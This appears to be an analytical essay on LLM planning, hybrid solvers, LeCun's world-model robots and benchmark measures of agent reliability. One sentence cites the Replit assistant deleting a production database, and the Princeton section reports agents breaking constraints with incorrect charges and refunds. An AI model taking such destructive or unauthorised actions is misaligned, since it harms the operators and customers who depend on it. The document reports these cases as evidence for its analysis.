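The loop was expensive to run, but it also produced many more correct plans. The cost per correct plan fell from about $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld and stayed at about $3.70 in TravelPlanner. A cheap model in a loop could also match an expensive one. GPT-4o-mini found 97% of meeting times in up to 50 rounds for $2.48, while the reasoning model o1-mini found 94% alone for $2.70. A classical planner was cheaper still where it applied. Valmeekam and colleagues report that Fast Downward solved all their planning problems on a personal computer at almost no cost. Kambhampati and colleagues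 concede that such solvers use far fewer resources than their own design, and they base their case for critics on problems that a solver's formal language can't express.

Since then, models have become much better at planning without outside help. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than a thousand steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools. In results they updated in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with half an hour per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, while GPT-3.5 had solved none.

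The researchers also replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped it with those, but in the other four it solved only seven fewer problems than before. This result is strong evidence against the claim in Kambhampati's title that LLMs can't plan.

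His case for critics doesn't depend on that claim. A classical planner that fails usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, while a language model may return a plan that looks fine but doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan step by step with a program called VAL and counted only those that passed. Without such a checker, a user could have received up to 115 faulty plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed in with the 245 good ones.

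The results also support Rossi's idea of choosing between solvers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A controller that picked the better solver for each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 problems. This total depends on knowing in advance which solver is better, but a company that handles the same kinds of problem every day could learn that.

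Search may remain a weak point for language models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning. Some asked whether an action was possible or what it would change. Others asked whether a goal could be reached or what every successful plan must pass through. Larger model size and longer written reasoning improved accuracy on the questions about single actions but helped little on those about reachability. The researchers also let the models record visited states and dead ends in files, but for seven of the eight models that could use the files, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary written reasoning. The study didn't include much larger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may not have this weakness.

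A separate program can also predict what each action would do. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that looked three moves ahead with a verified program scored 7.5 points, as many as it got with the real environment. A simple rule without planning scored 5.0, and random moves scored 3.8. When an LLM predicted the results of each move instead, the planner scored zero. This comparison somewhat favours the program, because the LLM was so slow that the planner could look only two moves ahead, and the software treated any reply it couldn't read as no change.

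### What a sound critic leaves unchecked

The visitor to San Francisco wanted to see as many friends as possible. As Gundawar and colleagues describe it, the critic for this task checks only for conflicts of time and place, so it would pass a schedule with Ashley alone, which has no conflicts. A further critic could count the friends, but it would have to compare the count with the largest number possible. A schedule that includes all four of four friends obviously reaches that maximum. If the best schedule so far includes seven of ten, someone has to show that no schedule includes eight, which usually takes a solver.

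Critics also can't determine whether a problem has a solution. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 block-stacking problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A sound critic would protect the user by rejecting all 54 plans, but even ten rounds of rejections wouldn't show whether the goal was impossible or the model had guessed badly. An exhaustive solver could determine which.

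Both solvers and critics need a formal statement of the problem. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models described each Sokoban puzzle in a formal language and passed it to a classical planner, but people had already written and verified the rules. Sokoban has only a handful of rules, while an airline's fare conditions fill many pages. Kambhampati and colleagues expect experts to write the rules for each field once, with an LLM's help, and users to clarify each request. That makes sense for an airline that changes thousands of bookings a day, but less for an errand that someone does once.

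LLMs can take over some of this work. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write critics for travel plans, and after small corrections these worked as well as the benchmark's own. But the researchers could compare them with the benchmark's critics, and a new field would have none. If the same model misreads a rule in the same way when writing both the critic and the plan, the faulty plan will pass.

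People make mistakes in formal statements too. The benchmark for finding meeting times came with a checker that accepted only one answer to each problem, although some had several. Gundawar and colleagues corrected this. The original checker would never have approved a bad time, so it was sound in Kambhampati's sense. But it would have rejected good ones, and the model would have used its remaining rounds trying to fix a correct schedule.

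A formal model can also be wrong about the world. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent that learns an unfamiliar game by writing a program that imitates it, then searches that program for a winning sequence of moves. A sequence that wins in the program may fail in the real game, so the agent makes one move at a time and stops following the plan if the screen differs from the program's prediction. A travel agent could likewise check each price again just before paying. Rechecking helps less if the couple has already bought a non-refundable flight when the hotel turns out to be full.

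Mathematics is unusually well suited to outside checking because a proof checker's rules cover everything that makes a proof valid. Other requirements, such as the right tone for an apology to a customer, may never be expressible in a formal language. Kambhampati and colleagues let LLMs critique style but don't claim any guarantee for those judgements.

### When the controller misjudges

SOFAI's controller has to predict whether slow thinking will be worth the extra time, and sometimes it isn't. In one of the six planning domains, which involves moving objects between places in a briefcase, Plansformer alone and SOFAI with Fast Downward each solved 23% of the problems. Plansformer averaged 2.8 seconds, while SOFAI averaged 27.7 because its controller kept calling a planner that rarely finished in time.

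Accepting a quick answer too readily is more dangerous. In the planning test, the controller could simulate every plan and detect the wrong ones. Without a way to check answers, it would have to rely on the fast solver's confidence and past record. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on problems like the lilies on the lake. The controller also has to assess what is at stake. A customer's request to move a flight by one day may look routine even if the new date would make her miss a connection she booked elsewhere.

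Suppose a fast solver handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong. The controller sends 80 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones to a slow solver. If the slow solver gets 1% of these 260 requests wrong, it adds two or three errors. The controller accepts the other 20 wrong answers, which go straight to customers. The system is therefore wrong on about 2.3% of requests, and even a perfect slow solver would lower that only to 2%.

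## The case for replacing the language model

In most of the hybrids that Rossi and Kambhampati have tested, a language model still makes the first proposal. Yann LeCun thinks a language model is the wrong foundation. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years, and he raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he thinks an agent needs a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation. The agent should use these predictions to compare several actions before taking one. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) quotes him as saying that he can't imagine a true agent without this ability.

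LeCun also doubts that text contains enough information to build such a model. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he put an LLM's training text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He estimated that a four-year-old, awake for about 16,000 hours so far, has taken in 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or fifty times as much. That assumes the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, and the post mentions another estimate of about 2. In his later debate with Adam Brown, LeCun gave the child's total as 10¹⁴ bytes, which The Decoder notes is about as much as the largest LLMs train on. On those figures, the remaining argument is that children learn how objects behave within months, while no robot can yet load a dishwasher.

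### How the proposed agent would move a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a worktop to a shelf. Its world model could be a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, much as an LLM is trained to predict the next word. But the possible next frames are endless, as LeCun objected in his debate with Brown, and many details, such as the texture of a carpet, are both unpredictable and irrelevant to moving the cup. LeCun says that he and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to get systems to learn from video by predicting pixels, and failed.

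His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each camera image into a set of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, takes the current representation and an action, and predicts the representation of the next image. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's representation of the real next image. The representation can therefore leave out the carpet and keep the position of the cup. However, the encoder may learn to produce the same numbers for every image, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Some developers prevent this by forcing the numbers to vary from image to image, and others by keeping the encoder fixed while the predictor learns.

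*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system of six modules, one of which is a world model. A configurator prepares the other modules for the task. The perception module estimates, for example, where a cup and a robot arm are, and the world model predicts where they will be after a movement. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse outcomes. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost, and a short-term memory records states and their costs. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable. The system can therefore calculate how a slight change to a movement would change the cost, and adjust the movement accordingly.

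The agent has two ways of acting, which VentureBeat traces to Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In Mode-1, a policy module goes straight from the perceived state to an action, much as a person reaches for a cup without thinking. In Mode-2, the actor first tries out actions in the world model. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, explain that the policy's suggestion can also give this search a good starting point. Mode-2 relies on a network that has learned from data, whereas Rossi's slow solvers usually apply rules. *LeWAM* (2026) comes close to this arrangement, with a single model that can either act directly or use its own predictions to choose among sampled actions.

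Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a planner from Meta that puts the main parts of Mode-2 into practice:

1. A person records an image of the finished scene, with the cup on the shelf, and the encoder turns it into a representation.
2. The encoder does the same with the current images from the robot's cameras.
3. The planner draws many random sequences of movements. For each sequence, the world model predicts the representation after the first movement, uses that to predict the next, and continues to the end.
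4. The planner gives each sequence an energy, which measures how far its predicted result is from the goal.
5. It keeps the sequences with the lowest energy, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats the process.
6. The robot starts to carry out the best sequence, looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

The energy is the sum of the differences between the two representations:

energy = |p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + …

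where p stands for the predicted numbers and g for those of the goal. If a representation had only three numbers, a goal of (2, 5, 1) and a prediction of (2, 4, 3) would give an energy of 0 + 1 + 2, or 3. RoboJEPA's encoder produces 1,664 numbers for each small patch of an image.

### Scoring whole answers

LeCun wants to treat reasoning in general as a search for low energy. In slides from a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) presents this as a way for machines to reason like Kahneman's System 2. An energy-based model assigns a single score to a complete answer, such as a whole itinerary. LeCun argues that because an LLM commits to one token after another, its chance of staying on track shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, calls this claim "a motivation, not a theorem".

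Miranda also explains why LLMs take less computation to run than energy-based models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, an LLM calculates 50,000 scores at each of 100 steps, or five million in all. To turn energies into probabilities, an energy-based model would have to add up a term for every possible answer, and the number of possible answers has 470 digits. A planner can skip this sum because it only has to compare the energies of two candidates, but it still has to find a good candidate among all the possible answers.

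Miranda points out that the proof checker Lean is already a hand-built energy function, because it classifies a whole proof as valid or invalid. The critics in Kambhampati's design, which check an LLM's guesses, fit the same description. LeCun's approach differs mainly in finding candidates by searching with a world model instead of generating them with an LLM. The two approaches could also be combined. Miranda's group plans to convert existing LLMs into energy-based models, which would keep what the LLMs learned from text.

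LeCun argues that such systems are easier to control because "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as VentureBeat quotes him. Designers could, for example, add a cost for spilling or breaking things. But the planner chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and these may not accomplish the goal. If the encoder can't distinguish a cup on the shelf from a cup just in front of it, both will have a low predicted cost, and the robot may let go too early. A sound critic has a similar limit.

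### What the robots can do

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) was the first large demonstration of this approach. Meta trained a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a predictor the effects of a robot's movements. The resulting planner could move objects in places that were not in its training data. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the planner took about 16 seconds to choose each action, while planning with predicted pixels took about four minutes.

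However, V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply intermediate goals, such as an image of the gripper holding the cup. Reaching down for a cup moves the gripper away from the shelf, so the energy rises before it falls, and a planner that accepts only immediate progress won't reach for the cup. LeCun proposes planning at several levels. For example, someone travelling from New York to Paris first decides to go to the airport and works out how to stand up from the chair later. In 2024 he said that nobody knew how to train a system to do this, and *VJEPA* (2026) notes that his proposal had no concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

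*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta, New York University and elsewhere, presented a working version in April. One world model predicts in large steps, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for a second model that plans individual movements. The researchers compared this planner with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Each robot made 50 attempts with a cup and 50 with a box.

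| System | Goal | Moving a cup | Moving a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, one level | Image | 0% | 0% |
| World model, two levels | Image | 70% | 60% |
| π0-FAST, vision-language-action | Text | 52% | 18% |
| π0.5, vision-language-action | Text | 68% | 36% |

With the cup, the two-level planner and π0.5 differed by one success in 50 attempts. The planner did better with the box and used about 1/77 as much training data, but an image of the finished scene gives a robot more information than a sentence does. Most of the planner's failures were due to misjudged depth and near misses. If failures were independent, a robot that moves one cup successfully 70% of the time would get ten different cups in a row onto the shelf about 3% of the time.

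For their October results, Zholus and colleagues used a much larger predictor, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Given one image of the final scene, it grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it elsewhere in 27%. π0.5 succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts at the same tasks. The researchers suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because its training recordings contain few instructions with the word "lift". They treat these figures as context, not a direct comparison, because the systems differ in training as well as in how they receive goals.

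Other designs have done better on their own tests. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which divides a scene into separate objects, scored 86.1% on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, Meta's update to V-JEPA 2. In placing an object, it scored 76.7% and V-JEPA 2.1 scored zero. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, showed that a model with about 15 million parameters could plan up to 48 times faster than larger ones in four simple simulated environments.

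AMI Labs says it wants to build controllable systems for uses where reliability matters, such as industrial control and healthcare, but it has not published comparable success rates. No one has compared any of these planners with a leading LLM, either on a robot or on office work such as rebooking a flight. The planners' results show that the method can work on real robots, but not that it makes an agent more reliable than an LLM.

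### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton, whose company Oak Lab builds agents that keep learning, argued in a 2025 conversation with Patel that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an agent needs to predict what will happen. A robot that predicts a cup will stay on the shelf can soon observe whether it did, but during pretraining an LLM's predictions are compared only with the next words in someone's account. Sutton added that predicting text isn't a real goal because it has no effect on the world, so the model has no basis for judging one action better than another.

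LeCun stresses that babies learn a great deal just by watching, but Sutton wants agents to act, see the results and update themselves throughout their working lives. Sutton's objection therefore also applies to RoboJEPA, which learned from recordings and doesn't change its weights when it drops a cup.

Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's objection because it lets a reasoning model learn from its own attempts, although people choose the problems and training stops before customers use the model. His case is strongest for details that an agent encounters only after deployment, such as an unusual fare rule. He hasn't shown how reliable the kind of agent he proposes would be.

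### World models inside language models

A common reply to LeCun is that predicting text well may require some model of the world the text describes. Brown's claim that LLMs develop internal pathways for mathematics is one version of this argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on planning problems with meaningless names is better evidence, because the model had to work out how each action changed the situation. But those problems came with all their rules written out, and tasks in a kitchen don't.

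蒋 describes contrary evidence from a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. Such a model could pass an ordinary test and then fail when a road is closed. The result may not apply to today's leading models, which learn from far more than taxi directions. Melanie Mitchell, who studied shortcuts on visual puzzles, says in the same article that LLMs often make mistakes with maps. She is also sceptical of the alternative. She thinks "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that researchers don't know what such a model would have to include.

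Many LLMs now take images as well as text, and the π models in the robot tests build on networks trained on both images and language. Some engineers now combine the two approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one system that feeds JEPA's representations of video into a vision-language-action model, and another that trains such a model to predict future states. An LLM with tools can also check the results of its actions, or write a world model as an ordinary program, as the game-playing agent Tycho does.

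LeCun's argument from physical experience has less force for office work, where the things an agent works with are already symbols. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database could have avoided the mistake without understanding physics, but it did need to predict what its command would do and compare that with its instructions, which is LeCun's more general point. A language model can do both in a scratchpad, but the generation loop doesn't require it to, whereas an agent in Mode-2 can't act until it has made a prediction.

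### When the learned model is wrong

A planner chooses based only on that prediction, which may be wrong. RoboJEPA's world model is itself autoregressive, so errors can build up there too. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, a one-level planner succeeded 84% of the time when the goal was 25 time steps away and 17% when it was 75 away. A two-level planner's success rate fell less, from 89% to 61%. Zholus and colleagues reduced the problem by training RoboJEPA on longer chains of its own predictions. Before that, larger models were often worse than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle.

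Searching for the best plan can make a robot more likely to act on its world model's mistakes. Suppose the model predicts the results of 99 out of 100 movement sequences correctly, but wrongly predicts that the last one, which knocks the cup over, will produce exactly the goal image. A robot that chose at random would pick the bad sequence 1% of the time, while a planner that compares all 100 and picks the one with the lowest energy would choose it every time. Replanning after each movement helps if the robot detects the mistake before the cup falls.

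A better world model wouldn't remove every failure. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that a planner with limited time can miss good sequences even when its world model is strong. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error falls steadily with more computing power but levels off above zero. With the current data and training, their largest models are already close to that limit.

RoboJEPA also predicts a single future for each sequence of movements. If a cup near the edge might stay or fall, the model can't represent that uncertainty, so the robot gets no signal to slow down or ask for help. *VJEPA* proposes a version that predicts a range of possible futures, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, only theory and toy experiments support it so far.

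## Whether reliability has risen with ability

The agents that LeCun and Sutton propose have almost no track record, but people have used language models daily for years. These models solve much harder problems than they did two years ago. Researchers disagree about whether the models have also become more reliable, partly because they measure reliability differently. Some check whether a model gets an easy question right every time, or whether an agent behaves the same way on each run. Others measure the length of the tasks an agent can finish, or how often it finishes real work without help. Depending on the measure, the improvement ranges from rapid to almost none.

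### Easy questions, asked more than once

Models have reached gold-medal standard at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, yet some still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, developed at Google, that is based on failures of this kind. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions, and covers 20 basic skills such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting rules. One prompt asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Models answer in a single turn, so the results don't depend on tools or a harness.

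The five best of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on one try. With four tries, each found at least one right answer in every family of related questions. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and related questions, their average score fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Random errors alone could explain much of that fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time.

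The less consistent models had a far bigger gap. In a group of 12 from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model found at least one right answer in 98.5% or more of the families, but consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. So the models differed much more in consistency than in their ability to answer these questions. This suggests that the strongest models are also much more reliable on easy questions, although it compares models with each other rather than with their predecessors.

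Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because a model that miscounts something in a picture then reasons from the wrong count. If the same split holds for a top model that gets 3% of its answers wrong, only about 0.8% of its answers contain errors unrelated to vision. An airline whose agent reads typed requests would care mainly about the 0.8%.

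Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models fail, so these percentages don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. They began with social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models and wrote questions that tested the same skills. They kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In all, 321 questions met these criteria.

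Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 easy questions and keeps only 50, each of which at least one model has failed. A model that failed two of the 1,000, both among the 50 kept, scores 96% on the test but 99.8% on the full set. The top models' real error rate on ordinary easy questions is therefore probably below 2–4%, but we can't tell from the test how far below.

The selection also affects comparisons between models. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time still has a 34% chance of at least one error in four attempts, so the filter lets in some questions that a model got wrong only by bad luck. The model will do better on those the next time without having improved. Kelly and colleagues also chose the seeds in May and June 2026 using the models then available, so the test may miss weaknesses that only newer models have.

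People wouldn't score 100% either. The METR staff failed about 5% of trivial tasks, so if their errors were independent, they would have got four in a row right about 81% of the time.

### Two years of agents at Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that take several steps to answer. They measured reliability with twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a public dashboard for the project, shows that the reliability gains were moderate on the structured airline tasks and barely visible on the open-ended questions.

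Predictability shows how the scoring works. Before the result is known, an agent states its confidence c that it has succeeded, from 0 to 1. The outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is based on a measure called the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose an agent rebooks ten flights and gets seven right, and it states 70% confidence every time. Each success adds a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, and each failure adds 0.7², or 0.49. The total is 2.10 and the average is 0.21, so the agent scores 1 − 0.21, or 0.79. A second agent also gets seven right, but it states 90% confidence for those seven and 20% for the three failures. Its squared errors total 0.19 and average 0.019, so it scores 0.98.

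The first agent is perfectly calibrated, since it claims 70% and achieves 70%, but its confidence doesn't show which three bookings to check. The second is slightly less well calibrated but much more useful, because its confidence helps separate successes from failures. Researchers call this ability discrimination. According to Princeton University, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has not improved consistently and has sometimes worsened.

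Consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. According to the dashboard, this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

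Rabanser and colleagues designed these metrics to be independent of accuracy, so they don't measure whether users see fewer failures than they did two years ago. The table shows their outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², and pass^4 for an agent with the same success rate p on every task.

| Success rate on each task | Outcome consistency | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 6% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 24% |
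| 90% | 0.64 | 66% |
| 97% | 0.88 | 89% |

An agent that improves from 30% to 70% accuracy scores no higher for consistency under this formula, yet a customer with four requests is about thirty times as likely to have all of them handled correctly. The robustness metrics also correct for accuracy, by dividing an agent's success rate under difficult conditions by its normal rate. An agent that drops from 80% to 76% when its tools time out therefore scores 0.95, the same as one that drops from 40% to 38%.

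Other features of the overall score also hold it down. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already handle technical faults so well that this part of robustness has little room to rise, though they vary much more in how they cope with a reworded request. Only a third of the consistency score depends on outcomes, and the rest depends on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. An agent that solves every task but scores 0.6 on each of those two parts gets 0.73 for consistency. That score might seem right to a bank that has to audit each decision, but the varying steps wouldn't matter to a traveller who got the correct ticket. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to leave the steps out of the score.

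Even so, the study found a real weakness. As the last two rows of the table show, outcome consistency would have risen sharply if agents had gone from succeeding sometimes to succeeding almost always. Most of the tested agents evidently hadn't got that far. The newest models broke their constraints much less often overall, but incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Safety and predictability scores rose almost everywhere when the researchers used a checked set of tasks, so some of the apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark.

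The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in summer 2026, so the two years of releases it covers don't include models released that autumn.

### METR's longer tasks

METR's time horizon mainly measures ability, but it also gives some information about reliability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, was not surprised by this and said such tasks needed much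 more work.

METR reads the horizon off a curve that predicts a model's success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The usual curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which the odds are even.

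On this curve, a longer horizon means fewer failures on short tasks. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. A model with a one-hour horizon then has even odds on a one-hour task, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has odds of 27 to 1 on the same task, or a success rate of about 96%. The odds may actually fall at a different rate, but either way, if horizons have really grown this fast, models must have become more reliable on tasks of any given length in METR's suite.

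That depends on whether METR's curve is right to assume that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

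Nguyen and Fithian compared the curves by repeatedly fitting them to about four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Their versions predicted better than METR's on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range the best models passed long ago. The critique therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that the fitting can't have produced it, because the curves don't use release dates.

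Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant to the November figures. Beyond the range of the old suite, difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time people need for a task, so a model might progress quickly through one range of the new tasks and stall in another. Human time is also a weaker guide outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found it predicted AI success poorly in video understanding and in a broad set of economically relevant tasks.

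They also found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent and METR's curve had given the right chance of success for each task, all the runs would have agreed in only about 60% of cases. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, so a second attempt at a failed task will often fail too.

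This seems to conflict with the low consistency Princeton found. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. METR's tasks give every run identical instructions and an automatic scorer. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer who can word things differently each time, so runs can diverge before the agent has made any choice. Unreliable results there may reflect how an agent copes with people more than whether it can carry out a fixed procedure.

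The exact horizon in hours is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, names one bias that could still alter it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and only METR has the data to check. METR said in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Its upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, even after it added more long tasks to narrow the range.

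### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI laboratories now publish some data on how their own staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
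|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The unassisted success rate doubled in the first band and nearly tripled in the second, but it varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

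A task that needed help didn't necessarily fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) takes the 25% to mean that three-quarters of such tasks failed, but some of those probably succeeded after a researcher stepped in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI data from earlier in the year, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band had needed at least one intervention. Needing help still costs money, since a person has to notice the problem and understand the work well enough to correct it.

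In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI reported that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

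Google's data support a more cautious view. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The 88% describes how people and agents divide the work, not how often agents make mistakes. A company may want an engineer involved in every important change however good the agent is, and a single sentence of guidance could count as steering. Unlike OpenAI's table, the figure also doesn't separate long tasks from short ones.

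The improvement in OpenAI's table can't be credited to better models alone either, because the whole system changed, including how much the company was prepared to spend on running it. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says such increases may reflect more expensive models and changes to the harness as well as more activity.

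### Naam's case against the charts

A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks is a much stronger result than a 46% success rate on OpenAI tasks of two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the data from the AI laboratories are the better guide. Benchmark tasks must be ones that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to be tidier than real work. In Naam's view, influential forecasts have therefore overestimated both what agents can do now and how fast they are improving.

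He compares horizons, the lengths of task that models complete with 80% success. For each laboratory's models, he converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into a METR horizon. The result is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was too high by factors of 111 and 114. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

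These times are so short, despite a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer in OpenAI's data. A curve of METR's type drawn through the two October figures, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The March figures give about 51 minutes and 13 minutes. On this rough calculation, agents got much better at tasks they usually failed but became dependable on few more of them. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

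The 80% figures are weak evidence, however, because they are far shorter than the shortest task in the table and small changes in the four percentages would change them greatly. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but this finding has the same weakness if it relies on a similar extrapolation.

One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. His comparison does rely on converted scores, and the conversion could be badly off. But it would have to be off by a factor of more than thirty to account for the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

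Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and METR's November study of how AI affects research there was heavily redacted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the ECI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the ECI. Epoch's work differs from writing code at Anthropic, but the result makes it harder to argue that the gap exists only at the other two companies.

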